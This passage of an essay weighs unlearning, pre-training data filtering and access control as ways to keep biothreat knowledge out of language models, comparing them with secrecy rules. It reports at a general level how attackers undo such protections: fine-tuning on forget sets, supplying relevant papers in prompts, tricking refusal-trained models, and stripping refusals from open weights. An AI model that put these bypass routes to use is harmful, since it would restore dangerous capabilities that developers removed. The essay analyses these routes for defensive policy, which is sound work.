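The same arithmetic applies to monitoring conversations, but a false alarm there does less harm. A person or another program can review a flagged conversation before anything happens to the user, as Anthropic's summarising system did. A document that a filter wrongly removes is missing from the model's training data, and no user can point to it and complain.

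### Where the analogy with secrecy fails

Because models learn mostly from public text, unlearning can limit the help a model gives but not access to the knowledge itself. Classification officers consider what a rival would gain from learning a fact, but a developer has to consider how much more someone would gain from an assistant that knows the fact than from a library and a search engine.

A capable model may also infer what the developer removed, or read it in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions on biological threats, the models used them well. Keeping a secret file from an official prevents that official from leaking it, but keeping a dangerous paper out of a model's training data doesn't prevent the model from explaining it once a user pastes it in.

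Secrecy rules also allow people with clearances to read the secrets they need, as weapons designers do with nuclear secrets. But when a developer removes knowledge by changing a model's parameters, everyone who uses that model loses it, including vaccine researchers who have good reason to want it.

The most awkward similarity is that a precise description of what to unlearn is itself sensitive. A complete forget set for a dangerous subject would give a malicious reader an organised collection of everything to study. Researchers already treat the existing sets with some care, and anyone who wants the WMDP biology documents has to register. O'Brien and colleagues also showed how such a collection could undo the unlearning, by training their models on the WMDP forget set to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge.

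Proxies reduce this danger. A vaguer target is safer for developers to share, but unlearning it also removes more harmless knowledge from the model. Li and colleagues chose a target they could publish, and their model lost knowledge of introductory virology. A company that worked with cleared specialists could write a narrower target, but outside researchers could not check whether it was sensible, and the company might end up holding Restricted Data. Officials could keep the exact target secret and publish only the harmless half of each pair, which would at least let teachers and doctors check whether the model still knew what they needed.

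### Access control and open weights

Many of these difficulties arise because developers have to choose a forget set without considering who will use the knowledge. Access control can vary by user, and two proposals apply this kind of managed access to a model's help. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model while letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the full one through the developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use papers when a trusted person is using it.

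For a model that stays on its developer's servers, controlling access seems the better approach. As with the Wassenaar exemptions for reporting software flaws, the rule can depend on who receives the information. The developer can change a user's access much more quickly than it can retrain a model. It can also keep records of what people ask, which may reveal a purpose that no single document would.

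One drawback of access control is that the developer has to check who people are and what they intend, which Li and colleagues treat as a problem that developers still need to solve. A professor at a famous university would probably get approval easily, but a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country might not, although some of them would benefit most from expert help. Someone could also steal an approved user's password, or trick the public version into answering if developers had only trained it to refuse. Removing a small amount of the most dangerous knowledge from the public version would limit the damage from such tricks.

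The strongest objection to relying on access control is that it doesn't work for models with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it without an account, delete its instructions to refuse, and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the most capable closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a dangerous capability that access control contains this year may be freely available next year.

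For these models, what the weights contain matters much more, and how the developer removed the knowledge matters too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop people from teaching an open model the hazardous material again. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections of this kind within a few hundred steps of further training. Their own models, trained on filtered data, resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. This is good evidence for filtering before training, although the models were small and the tests measured proxy knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm.

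But none of the defences tested worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the relevant papers with each question. Filtering an open model therefore protects best against people who can't find those papers or don't know which ones matter. Filtering also makes mistakes harder to correct, because the developer has to choose what to remove before it can test what the finished model can do. If the choice is wrong, the developer can fix the next model but not the copies people have already downloaded.
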